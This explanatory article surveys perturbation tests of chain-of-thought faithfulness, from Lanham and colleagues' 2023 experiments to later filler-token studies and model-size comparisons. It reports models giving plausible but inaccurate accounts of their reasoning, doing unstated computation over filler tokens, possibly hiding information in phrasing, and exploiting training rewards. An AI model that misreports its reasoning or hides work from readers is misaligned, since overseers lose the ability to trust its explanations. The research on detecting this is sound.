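# Measuring chain-of-thought faithfulness with perturbation tests, and comparing results across studies

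## What a perturbation test measures

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it gives its answer. In a perturbation test, a researcher changes this text, or something upstream of it, and records whether the answer changes too. The aim is to learn how closely the written reasoning is connected to the way the model reached its answer. Much current work assumes this connection. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 by their claims about chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depends on the text reflecting the model's internal computation.

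### From question to answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the text so far, and the software picks one and appends it. The reasoning a model writes therefore becomes part of the input for its answer. If x is the question, c the reasoning and a the answer, the model generates c given x, then a given both x and c, so the question is still in the input when the model answers.

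*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), whose designs many later studies copy, separates the model's reasoning from its final answer. The prompt gives a multiple-choice question and the phrase "Let's think step by step", and the model writes its reasoning, four sentences on average. The researchers then add a fixed request for the single most likely answer and record the probability of each option. In one question, 30% of an invented people own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3, gets 7.2% and picks the matching option. Because the reasoning sits in its own block, a researcher can put other text there and repeat the same final request.

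The multiplication is written before the choice, but Lanham and colleagues warn that this order does not show that it caused the choice. The model's answer may already have been fixed before it wrote a word, in which case the text is post-hoc reasoning.

### Faithfulness

The usual definition of faithfulness is older than chain-of-thought prompting. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which covers explanations of language-processing models in general, defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

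An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Barez and colleagues describe how interpretability researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. They found features that worked like a lookup table ("something near 36" plus "something near 60") alongside features that did ordinary addition. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it plausibly described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, but it didn't mention the lookup.

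Jacovi and Goldberg concluded from the distinction that human raters should not score faithfulness, because a rater who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argued that faithfulness should be measured by degree, for a particular model, task or region of inputs, rather than as a yes-or-no property. Their reason was that every explanation simplifies, so it will always depart from the process on some input. Most perturbation results are reported as degrees of this kind.

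Faithfulness in this sense cannot be measured directly, though, because nobody has an independent record of a large model's reasoning process to compare the text against. Lanham and colleagues list this as a key limitation of their own work. An experimenter can instead change the text and see what happens to the answer.

### Two paths to the answer

The question can affect a model's answer through the reasoning or directly, since the model can still draw on the question when it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes faithful reasoning as information that travels through the text, and the direct path as a shortcut around it.

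Editing the reasoning text tests whether the reasoning affects the answer. The researcher keeps the question fixed, replaces the reasoning c with an altered version c′, and compares the answers. To test the shortcut, in which the question affects the answer directly, the researcher keeps the reasoning fixed and changes the question.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) measures both the indirect effect, which passes through the written reasoning, and the direct effect, which does not. One question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. The reasoning is that one is a god of the sea and the other of fire, which points to no. GPT-4 then wrote a variant about Neptune, with the reasoning that both are sea gods. Giving the model the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning measures the indirect effect, and giving it the Neptune question with the Vulcan reasoning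 measures the direct effect. Both are scored as differences in accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of about 1, so nearly all of the effect passed through the text. GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 21 points and a direct effect of 30.

The balance also varies by task within one model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on six tasks. On GSM8K word problems, replacing the numbers in the reasoning with random digits cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while planting a wrong suggested answer in the prompt, with the reasoning held fixed, made no difference (74.6%). On long addition sums, the pattern was reversed. Random digits in the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while the planted suggestion lowered it to 22.8%. Bao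 and colleagues call the word-problem pattern a causal chain. They call the addition pattern a common cause, because the question shapes both the reasoning and the answer while the reasoning has no detectable influence of its own. In three of the six tasks, the question and the reasoning each influenced the answer directly. They counted an influence only where a significance test found an effect, so failing to find one does not show that there was none.

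When an edit to the reasoning changes the answer, it is fairly clear that something in the text mattered. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, point out that if the researcher shows the model corrupted reasoning and then asks for the answer in a separate turn, the model can solve the question again from scratch. A model that normally relies on its written reasoning could do this and appear never to have needed it.

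### Reliance without faithfulness, and the reverse

A perturbation test edits the reasoning text to measure reliance, the degree to which the answer causally depends on that text. Faithfulness also requires the text to describe the process correctly. Reliance and a correct description can each be present without the other.

Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, which has a third side of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. Suppose someone adds a false line to the prompt saying that the three lengths sum to 32. The model may write out the same sensible steps but put 32 in the last one and answer 32, without mentioning the added line. If it takes its final answer from that last step, changing the step back to 30 would change the answer. The answer then relies heavily on the written reasoning, and the text would do very well on a perturbation test. But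 the text is still a bad account of what happened, because it presents a copied number as the result of an addition.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) gives evidence that text can work this way. The study took reasoning that models wrote after seeing a hint, but that never mentioned the hint, and placed it after the original question without the hint. In its main test, which attributed the hint to a professor, the hinted answer still became more probable for all three small models on all three datasets.

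In the reverse case, a perturbation test finds zero reliance on a faithful explanation. Suppose a model is asked for the total price of two items at 3 dollars each and one at 4 dollars. It writes that 2 × 3 = 6 and 6 + 4 = 10, and answers 10. Suppose also that the network computed the 6 and then the 10 internally before it wrote anything, so the text describes the computation accurately. If we delete or corrupt the text, the model still answers 10, because it can do the sum unaided. Lanham and colleagues allow for this when they note that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

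On easy problems, models often write text they do not need to reach the answer. Jia and Mu corrupted one step in correct GSM8K solutions by Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, cut off everything after it and had the model continue from the corrupted step. Only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. Jia and Mu confine their claims to the text's effect on the answer, and make no claim about whether the original steps accurately described the model's computation.

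Lanham and colleagues measure reliance because, if the reasoning does not affect the answer, there is no strong reason to expect the reasoning to be accurate. If it does affect the answer, there are fewer ways for it to be unfaithful, though some remain. For instance, the phrasing could carry hidden information. They meant each test to rule out one kind of failure, not to certify a chain of thought as faithful.

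Edits to the text of a chain of thought are worst at catching omissions. Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must be relevant to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, the text must disclose the important causes (completeness), and the reasoning should follow correct standards (soundness). They hold soundness less strictly because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Editing the text gives evidence about relevance and dependence, but it cannot reveal an important cause that the text never mentions.

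Jia and colleagues also require completeness but define it differently, as I(x; a | c) ≈ 0, which means that once the reasoning is known, the question carries almost no further information about the answer. The triangle text would pass this test because anyone could predict the answer from the number 32 in its last step. It would fail the version of Barez and colleagues because it omits the added line. Zaman and Srivastava would not count such an omission as unfaithful in itself, because they think any written account of a computation spread across a whole network has to leave things out. This disagreement is largely about what "faithfulness" should mean, and further edits to the text will not resolve it.

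The terminology in the literature is confusing because a score labelled "faithfulness" in a perturbation study usually measures reliance. Paul and colleagues use "reasoning faithfulness" for how reliably a model uses its steps to arrive at a correct answer, which is closer to reliance. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) also report faithfulness scores in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, but they state that they measure faithfulness as reliance and that this is only one facet of it.

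### Where the change goes

Researchers can edit the reasoning text by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with meaningless filler. They can edit the prompt, often by adding a hint that favours one answer, and let the model write new reasoning. They can also change the model's weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) erased the information in individual reasoning steps from the weights and checked whether the model's prediction changed.

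### Scoring the effect

Let a be the model's original answer, p its probability given the original reasoning, and p′ the probability of that same answer after the edit. Resck and colleagues use three scores, and most of the literature uses some version of them:

- flip = 1 if the most probable answer after the edit differs from a, and 0 if it does not; the flip rate is the average of this over all the cases tested
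- probability drop = p − p′
- log-probability drop = ln p − ln p′ = ln(p / p′)

Some studies report one minus the flip rate, the same-answer rate, or the area over a curve of it (AOC). The choice between flips and drops matters more than it may seem. Here are two questions with two answer options each:

| | p | p′ | Other option after the edit | Flip | Probability drop | Log-probability drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
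| Question A | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.45 | no | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Question B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | yes | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The edit caused a much larger drop on question A, but only question B counts as a flip. Flip rate and average drop would therefore rank sets of such questions in opposite order. A hundred questions like A would have a flip rate of 0% and an average drop of 0.35, while a hundred like B would have a flip rate of 100% and an average drop of 0.04.

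With two options, an answer flips when its probability falls below 0.5. An answer that starts at 0.99 must drop by more than 0.49 to flip, while one that starts at 0.52 needs to drop by only a little more than 0.02. A flip rate therefore depends on the model's initial confidence as well as the size of the edit's effect. With four options, the threshold also depends on how the other three divide the remaining probability. An answer can stay on top at 0.26 if they share the rest evenly, or be overtaken at 0.49 if one of them has all the rest. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel et al., 2024) makes a related objection to tests that edit the input and count only changed predictions. Its metric uses the shift in the model's whole distribution over the answers.

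The two drops can also rank questions differently. Among four options, a fall from 0.30 to 0.10 is a probability drop of 0.20, smaller than question A's, but a log-probability drop of 1.10, more than twice as large as question A's. A probability drop can never exceed p, so it is always small for answers that start with a low probability. Resck and colleagues mainly use logarithms for this reason, because their models were less confident in some languages than in others. However, ln(p / p′) grows without limit as p′ approaches zero, so a few extreme cases can dominate an average.

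In their data, the two drops ranked individual cases almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 1.00 depending on the edit. Much of this agreement probably came from high starting probabilities. The median rounded to 1.00, and when p is close to 1, both scores depend on p′ alone. Drops and flips agreed less closely, at about 0.8 or slightly higher for truncated and filler text, 0.64 for paraphrases and 0.48 for inserted mistakes, where most drops left the answer unchanged. Flip rates remain popular partly because they require only the answers, whereas drops require token probabilities.

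A high flip rate does not always mean that the model relies on its reasoning as it should. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) treats the flip rate as a function of how strong the edit is. An edit that wrecks the reasoning should change the answer, but a light paraphrase should not, so a 40% flip rate would be low for the first and alarmingly high for the second. Some flips may also be unrelated to the edit, since a model that samples its text can give different answers on two identical runs.

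## Four edits to the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model (2023)

Lanham and colleagues, all but one of them at Anthropic, published their four edits in July 2023. They applied them to a single language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), fine-tuned with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. Early answering and adding mistakes test whether the model's reasoning text is post-hoc. Filler tokens test whether the model uses the extra tokens for computation that the text doesn't describe. Paraphrasing tests whether the choice of words carries useful information that a human reader would miss.

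### Eight tasks and 100 chains per question

The questions came from eight multiple-choice benchmarks. AQuA contains algebra word problems, and LogiQA contains logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam. MMLU covers 57 subjects, mostly with exam questions. HellaSwag questions involve choosing between several continuations of a text, and TruthfulQA is designed to draw out common misconceptions. OpenBookQA, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge contain school science questions. Lanham and colleagues picked these tasks because they expected written reasoning to help. It raised accuracy on seven of them and lowered it on HellaSwag.

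For each question, the model wrote 100 chains of thought at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. Near 0 it almost always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so at 0.8 the chains for one question differ. A standard tool split each chain into sentences, and each sentence counted as one step. The chains averaged four steps, and 89% had between three and six.

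All four edits keep the question and the closing request for the most likely answer. In early answering and filler tokens, the model answers immediately from the edited text. In adding mistakes and paraphrasing, it first rewrites the rest of the reasoning, starting from the edited part, and then answers. The edit can therefore affect the answer through the new sentences as well as directly, and the answer can also change by chance because the new sentences are randomly sampled.

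### Early answering

In the question about television owners, the model's chain has four sentences. The third calculates the 7.2% and the fourth names the matching option. In the early answering test, the model answers after seeing zero, one, two, three and four sentences of this chain. The score is how often the answer matches the one given after the full chain. The answer depended on the text if the model picks 7.2% only once the multiplication is included, but not if it already picks 7.2% with zero sentences.

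Lanham and colleagues infer that reasoning steps are post-hoc if adding them no longer changes the answer. This doesn't always follow, because a chain can settle the answer before its last step. In the television example, the answer should stop changing after the third sentence even if the model relies on every word, because the fourth only names the option. Answers from earlier truncation points are better evidence of whether the model relies on its reasoning, especially the answer it gives with no reasoning at all.

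The effect of the reasoning varied widely by task. It changed the answer less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA. On AQuA, answers based on truncated reasoning matched the final answer at a low rate until the last two sentences of the reasoning.

### Computing the area over the curve

To get one number per task, Lanham and colleagues plot the same-answer rate against the share of the chain that remains, and take the area over the curve (AOC). If the answer never changes, the curve is flat at 100% and the AOC is 0. Suppose that four-sentence chains on some task give these rates:

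| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chain | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Same-answer rate | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The usual way to find the area is to join neighbouring points with straight lines, which makes four trapezoids. Each is 0.25 wide, and its height is the mean of the two rates at its sides:

- area under the curve = 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.55 + 0.70 + 0.90) = 0.65
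- AOC = 1 − 0.65 = 0.35

Another researcher might leave out the last point, which is 100% by definition, and subtract the plain average of the other four from 1, giving 1 − 0.575 = 0.425. Both methods are reasonable, and Lanham and colleagues don't state which they used. They say only that they computed an AOC for each chain length and then averaged these, weighting each length by its share of the chains.

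For a chain of n sentences with a same-answer rate of s₀ when no reasoning remains, the results under the two rules differ by (1 − s₀) / 2n. In the example, this is 0.6 / 8 = 0.075. For a four-sentence chain, the difference is at most about 0.01 on ARC Easy, where s₀ is above 0.9, and more than 0.075 on AQuA, where s₀ is below 0.4. The choice of rule can't explain the gap between those two tasks, but it could easily make two studies of the same task disagree by several hundredths.

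### Adding mistakes

Adding mistakes, like early answering, tests for post-hoc reasoning, but it inserts wrong information instead of removing information. If the model had already determined its answer and wasn't using the text, an error in the text shouldn't change the answer.

Lanham and colleagues used the pretrained version of the model, before its fine-tuning as an assistant, to write the errors. They gave it the question, one sentence of the reasoning and a few worked examples. In one example, a sentence describing pro bono work as voluntary and unpaid is changed to say that it is legally required. The researchers then replaced the original sentence with the altered one, removed everything after it, and had the assistant model continue from there.

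In the television question, the altered sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then took 20% of 30% and got 6%, which wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues report that the model often picks the option closest to its result when the result isn't listed, and they offer this case as an illustration. But the original answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had chosen it, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer, even though the model had used the error in its arithmetic. Multiple-choice options can therefore hide the effect of an error and make the model's reliance on its written reasoning look lower than it is.

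The results also depend on the quality of the errors. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the altered sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to 20% may have contained no mistake at all.

Chance has the opposite effect, because the model resamples the rest of the chain and its answer could change even without a mistake. For the paraphrasing test, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often two independently written chains reach the same answer, but they don't subtract such a baseline from the mistake scores. A cleaner control would cut the chain at the same sentence, leave that sentence correct, and let the model continue.

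### Results by task

The table gives the model's accuracy on each task in percent, the gain from reasoning in points, and both AOC scores.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain | AOC, adding mistakes | AOC, early answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | +15.3 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | +1.0 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | +3.8 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
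| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | −4.7 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | +4.4 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | +2.7 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| ARC Challenge | 88 | 90 | +2.3 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| ARC Easy | 96 | 96 | +0.8 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The two tests rank the tasks in almost the same order, which is some evidence that they measure something in common. The mistake scores are higher on every task. Resampling probably accounts for part of this. A wrong sentence can also pull the model towards a particular wrong answer, whereas a missing sentence only gives it less help. The curves also cover slightly different ranges. The mistake test plots results against the share of the chain before the error, which is always below 100% because the error itself takes up a sentence, so its curve has no point at 100%, where the early-answering curve ends.

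Lanham and colleagues found little sign that the model relies most on its reasoning where the reasoning helps most. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, though reasoning raised its accuracy by only about 1 point. Reasoning lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by almost 5 points, yet its AOC is higher than that of several tasks that gained. The correlation between early-answering AOC and accuracy gain is about 0.72 across all eight tasks, but about −0.10 without AQuA.

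The AOC can be high even when the accuracy gain is small. The accuracy gain is the number of answers that the reasoning corrects minus the number that it makes wrong, while the AOC counts changes in both directions, as well as changes from one wrong answer to another. On LogiQA, the model changed many answers, but its accuracy barely rose.

Accuracy without reasoning predicts the AOC much better, with a correlation of about −0.94 with the early-answering score, whether or not AQuA is included. This fits Lanham and colleagues' suggestion that the model relies more on its written reasoning when it can't do the task without it. They also considered whether AQuA and LogiQA score high because both involve logical steps that lead visibly to a conclusion. After experimenting with models of other sizes, they doubted that the task alone was responsible.

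The link with unaided accuracy is partly arithmetic. On ARC Easy the model was right about 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so it must have been right both times on at least 92% of chains. The reasoning could therefore have changed at most about 8% of the answers, and the early-answering score had to start near zero. Adding mistakes has no such ceiling, because a model that followed its text closely would switch from a right answer to a wrong one when the text contained an error. The score of 0.07 for adding mistakes on ARC Easy is therefore better evidence of low reliance than the 0.02 for early answering.

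### Paraphrasing

Lanham and colleagues thought that training might encourage a model to hide useful information in its phrasing. Human feedback rewards correct answers but may also penalise length, which would favour packing information into fewer words. It may also favour disguising content that raters dislike.

In this test, a language model paraphrases the opening sentences of the chain. It doesn't see the question, so it can't steer the text towards the right answer. The assistant model then continues the chain from the paraphrased opening and answers the question. Lanham and colleagues didn't paraphrase whole chains because the closing sentences nearly always state the answer, and any competent paraphrase would repeat it.

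Accuracy after paraphrasing closely matched the original accuracy on almost all tasks, however much of the chain was paraphrased. The test also measured how often the answer stayed the same. If the wording carried a hidden code, a partial paraphrase should corrupt it and force the model to reconstruct its reasoning, so the same-answer rate should stay flat or fall as more of the chain is paraphrased. Instead, the rate mostly rose smoothly. Six-sentence chains on AQuA and LogiQA were slight exceptions, with flatter curves at the start.

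They concluded that phrasing is unlikely to be the source of the accuracy gain. The evidence comes mostly from AQuA, because reasoning added less than 5 points on the other tasks, leaving little gain for a paraphrase to remove. The test also cannot detect information carried by the choice of facts or the order of the points, because a good paraphrase preserves both.

### Filler tokens in 2023

The filler-token edit tests whether the reasoning text helps mainly by giving the model more computation before it answers. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes every token through a fixed number of layers, and each position can use results from earlier positions. More tokens before the answer therefore allow more computation, whatever the tokens are. If that explained the benefit, the content of the written steps might not matter.

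Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole chain with repetitions of a space and three dots. They increased the length from zero in steps of five tokens, up to the longest of the 100 chains for that question. The model answered straight after the dots, with no new reasoning. Accuracy didn't rise on any task, and it fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because long rows of dots were unlike anything in the model's training. The researchers concluded that extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain from reasoning.

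### No rule for combining the tests

Lanham and colleagues give no rule for reaching an overall verdict when a chain does badly on early answering and well on the other tests. ARC Easy roughly fits this pattern, with very low AOC scores and no sign of hidden phrasing or of a benefit from filler. Because the researchers have no independent record of the model's reasoning, they can't tell how much weight each experiment deserves or whether their list of possible failures is complete.

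They also warn against applying the results to models trained differently. A purely pretrained model has learned to continue text plausibly, so it may follow its own reasoning more closely than an assistant that has learned to please human raters, and it might change its answer more often when that reasoning contains a mistake.

### Newer models and filler tokens

Of the four results, the one on filler tokens has held up least well. Early follow-up work supported it. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler than when they answered directly. But they also showed that transformers trained to use filler can do as well with it on certain tasks as with a written chain of thought. They warned that the failure of models at the time was weak evidence about larger ones.

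*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) reports gains in models with no known training of this kind. The prompt gave ten solved examples, a problem, and then a count from 1 to some number, after which the model had to answer immediately. On 907 fairly easy competition maths problems, counting to 300 raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45.2% to 51.0%. Rows of dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the earliest model to benefit measurably from filler or from repeating the problem. A follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), tested questions that chain facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. It reports that filler raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 46% to 60% on two-step questions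 and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions.

Other groups widened the range of models and tasks. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 models multi-step arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, with a count from 1 to 100 as filler. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two large Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks with a clear intermediate value. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, went back to MMLU and ARC Challenge, two of the 2023 benchmarks, with open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Some of their results, as accuracy in percent:

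| Study | Model | Task | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | GPT-4 | arithmetic | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Greenblatt | DeepSeek V3 | arithmetic | 16.7 | 18.0 |
| Greenblatt | Claude Opus 4.5 | arithmetic | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | multiplication | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Baherwani and colleagues | GLM-5 | multiplication | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | system of equations | 31.1 | 61.0 |
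| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2 | system of equations | 18.4 | 36.4 |
| Jang and colleagues | SmolLM2-1.7B | ARC Challenge | 42.7 | 53.0 |
| Jang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | MMLU | 82.5 | 82.7 |

The benefit depends on the task, the model, the kind of filler and the prompt. DeepSeek V3 did not improve significantly on Greenblatt's arithmetic but nearly doubled its score on systems of equations. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and found that digits of pi hurt its multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples but helped when it had ten. Counting gave no benefit with ten examples, so a study that used only counting would have missed the effect.

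Three of the models that Baherwani and colleagues tested don't let researchers write the start of the reply, so their results may reflect which replies were counted. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the largest gain on arithmetic, 30 points. Greenblatt recorded a fall from 53.2% to 31.8% for Gemini 3 Pro on arithmetic, but couldn't switch off the model's reasoning and marked any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. Some filler settings made such replies much more common, which may explain the fall.

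#### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues looked inside the network for direct evidence that the model solves the problem while it reads the dots, which a gain in accuracy doesn't show by itself. They used a logit lens, which converts the network's internal state at a given layer and position into the token it most resembles. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two factual values, such as atomic numbers, the first number appeared over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers usually still appeared but the sum didn't.

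They then ran a perturbation test on these internal states. They took pairs of questions that differed in only one fact and copied the stored state from one question into the other, only at the dots. The swap raised the answer that fitted the copied fact from 96th to 11th among the model's candidate tokens, but the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases. On systems of equations, the swap changed the answer 35% of the time but produced the other question's answer just 6% of the time. So the dots hold information that affects the answer, but the model evidently uses other routes too.

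Shi and colleagues (2025) argue for a less striking explanation in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, that long runs of meaningless tokens shift the network's activations on the meaningful ones, which makes key information easier to use. They improved reasoning by shifting the activations directly, without adding tokens. One result from Baherwani and colleagues also points away from hidden problem-solving. In a multiplication test on Qwen3-235B without worked examples, filler still helped when they blocked the filler positions from drawing on any earlier text, including the question. The improvement in that test can't have come from work on the particular problem at those positions.

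Both mechanisms probably exist, in different models and tasks. Something like the second may explain why the smallest model gained most in Jang and colleagues' work, while in Greenblatt's tests the benefit appeared mostly in stronger models. Jang and colleagues themselves think extra positions make up for a small model's limited capacity.

#### The 2023 conclusion after these results

The result for the 2023 model still stands, but Lanham and colleagues' broader suggestion that models don't use extra computation for helpful unstated reasoning is wrong for several later models. On the multiplication task, Baherwani and colleagues also told Claude Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised its success on those cases from 33.5% to 44.5%, and its accuracy on the remaining multiplications held up. The filler was a row of numbers, so a reader could not tell from it that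 the model was checking whether the product was odd.

Better models are one reason for the change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from the same period as the 2023 study, gained nothing from filler even on the arithmetic where Opus 4.5 gained 12 points. The choice of tasks probably contributed too. Most of the 2023 benchmarks test knowledge more than calculation, and the two larger Qwen2.5 models that Jang and colleagues tested in 2025 gained almost nothing on MMLU and ARC Challenge. The prompts also differ, since Lanham and colleagues gave no worked examples with filler.

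Filler still helps much less than written reasoning. On Greenblatt's competition problems, it raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.2% to 51.0%, about an eighth of the way to the 90.6% the model reached when it could reason in up to 12,000 tokens. There is also little evidence so far that models hide separate work behind meaningful text. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on pairs of maths questions, with rewards meant to encourage it to work on the second question while writing about the first. The model learned to exploit the rewards, but it never put information about the second question into the first piece of reasoning.

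For newer models, the filler result changes how to interpret the early answering test. Cutting a chain short removes both the content of the missing sentences and their token positions. In 2023 the positions alone did not seem to help, so Lanham and colleagues could attribute a changed answer to the lost content. With a model like Opus 4.5, a researcher would need to replace the missing sentences with an equal length of filler to separate the two effects.

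## Model size: the 2023 trend and its replication

On easy science questions, the 175-billion-parameter model barely used its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues then asked whether a smaller model would use it more. They expected so, because a smaller model may need the text to reach an answer that a large model can often predict confidently without it. Researchers call it inverse scaling when a larger model does worse than a smaller one on some measure.

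### A shortcut for comparing sizes

Running the full tests on every model would have taken too much computing, so Lanham and colleagues used the same-answer rate with and without reasoning text:

- S = questions answered alike with and without reasoning ÷ all questions

S is the starting point of the early-answering curve, where no sentences of the chain of thought remain. A high S means the model relies little on its chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* justifies using S as a shortcut because it predicts the results of the fuller tests, such as the order of the eight tasks by AOC.

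That order comes from one model, so it gives weaker support for comparisons between models. Suppose two models both have an S of 0.40 on chains of four sentences. One reaches its final answer after the first sentence, and the other only after the last. Their AOCs by the trapezoid method are 0.08 and 0.53, but the shortcut doesn't distinguish them.

Answers can also change by chance between runs, as in the adding-mistakes test, and the size comparison doesn't subtract a baseline for this. A weaker model's answers probably vary more, which lowers its S and makes it look more reliant on the text.

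### The peak at 13 billion parameters

The models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, and all were fine-tuned with human feedback to act as assistants. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. On six, it changed its answer more often than any other model. The two exceptions to this second result were AQuA and LogiQA, the tasks on which the largest model relied most on its written reasoning.

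On most tasks, reliance on written reasoning rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the smaller models couldn't use written reasoning, since it raised their accuracy little or not at all. On four tasks, the model that relied most on reasoning also gained the most from it. They concluded that only models within a certain range of ability on a task seem to reason faithfully, and that someone who needs a trustworthy explanation may do better with a less capable model.

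They checked this on addition problems, where they could control the difficulty. Each problem had 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits, and the model wrote its answer freely instead of choosing from a list of options. For 95 + 86 + 98 + 42 + 16 + 63 + 58 + 34, the largest model added the numbers in pairs, then added the four results to get 492. S rose with model size on every version of the task, and at a given size it was higher on easier sums.

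With free-form answers, two wrong answers rarely match by luck, as they can in multiple choice. But free-form answers tie S closely to the model's accuracy without reasoning. If a model gets 20% of sums right without reasoning and 90% with it, S can exceed 20% only if the model repeats some of its wrong answers. So the addition results are good evidence that models need the text less on easy sums, but they don't show whether the written steps are accurate. Lanham and colleagues left out the two smallest models because they didn't reliably answer with a whole number, so the results can't show whether reliance first rises with size among the smallest models.

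### Three open model families

All the 2023 models came from one private series. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on the same eight benchmarks with three families of openly available models:

- Llama 2, in its chat versions, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters
- FLAN-T5, with 77 million to 11.3 billion, plus the related FLAN-UL2 with 20 billion
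- Pythia DPO, with 70 million to 2.8 billion

Llama 2 and Pythia DPO had training on human preferences, like the 2023 models. The FLAN models had training on written instructions only.

Bentham and colleagues also found inverse scaling, but they put the turning point at about 1 billion parameters for Pythia and below 7 billion for Llama 2, rather than at 13 billion. The evidence for both turning points is weaker than these figures suggest.

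When both conditions use the same shuffled order of options, Llama 2's average S across the eight tasks rises with model size, from 58% to 60% to 65%. The smallest model has the lowest average, so the turning point, if there is one, must be below 7 billion parameters. S was lower for the largest model than for the smallest on only two tasks, AQuA and MMLU. On both, reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy by at least 10 points, so there were more answers to correct.

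Pythia's turning point depends on the order of the options. Averaging the published scores over the eight tasks gives these values of S, in percent:

| Pythia model | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original option order | 98 | 82 | 88 | 24 | 29 | 30 |
| Options shuffled, same order with and without reasoning | 99 | 99 | 85 | 36 | 32 | 29 |

With the original order, S is lowest at 1 billion parameters, but with the shuffled order it keeps falling all the way to the largest model. No Pythia model did noticeably better than guessing on any task in the shuffled run, so these results can't show that reliance falls as ability grows.

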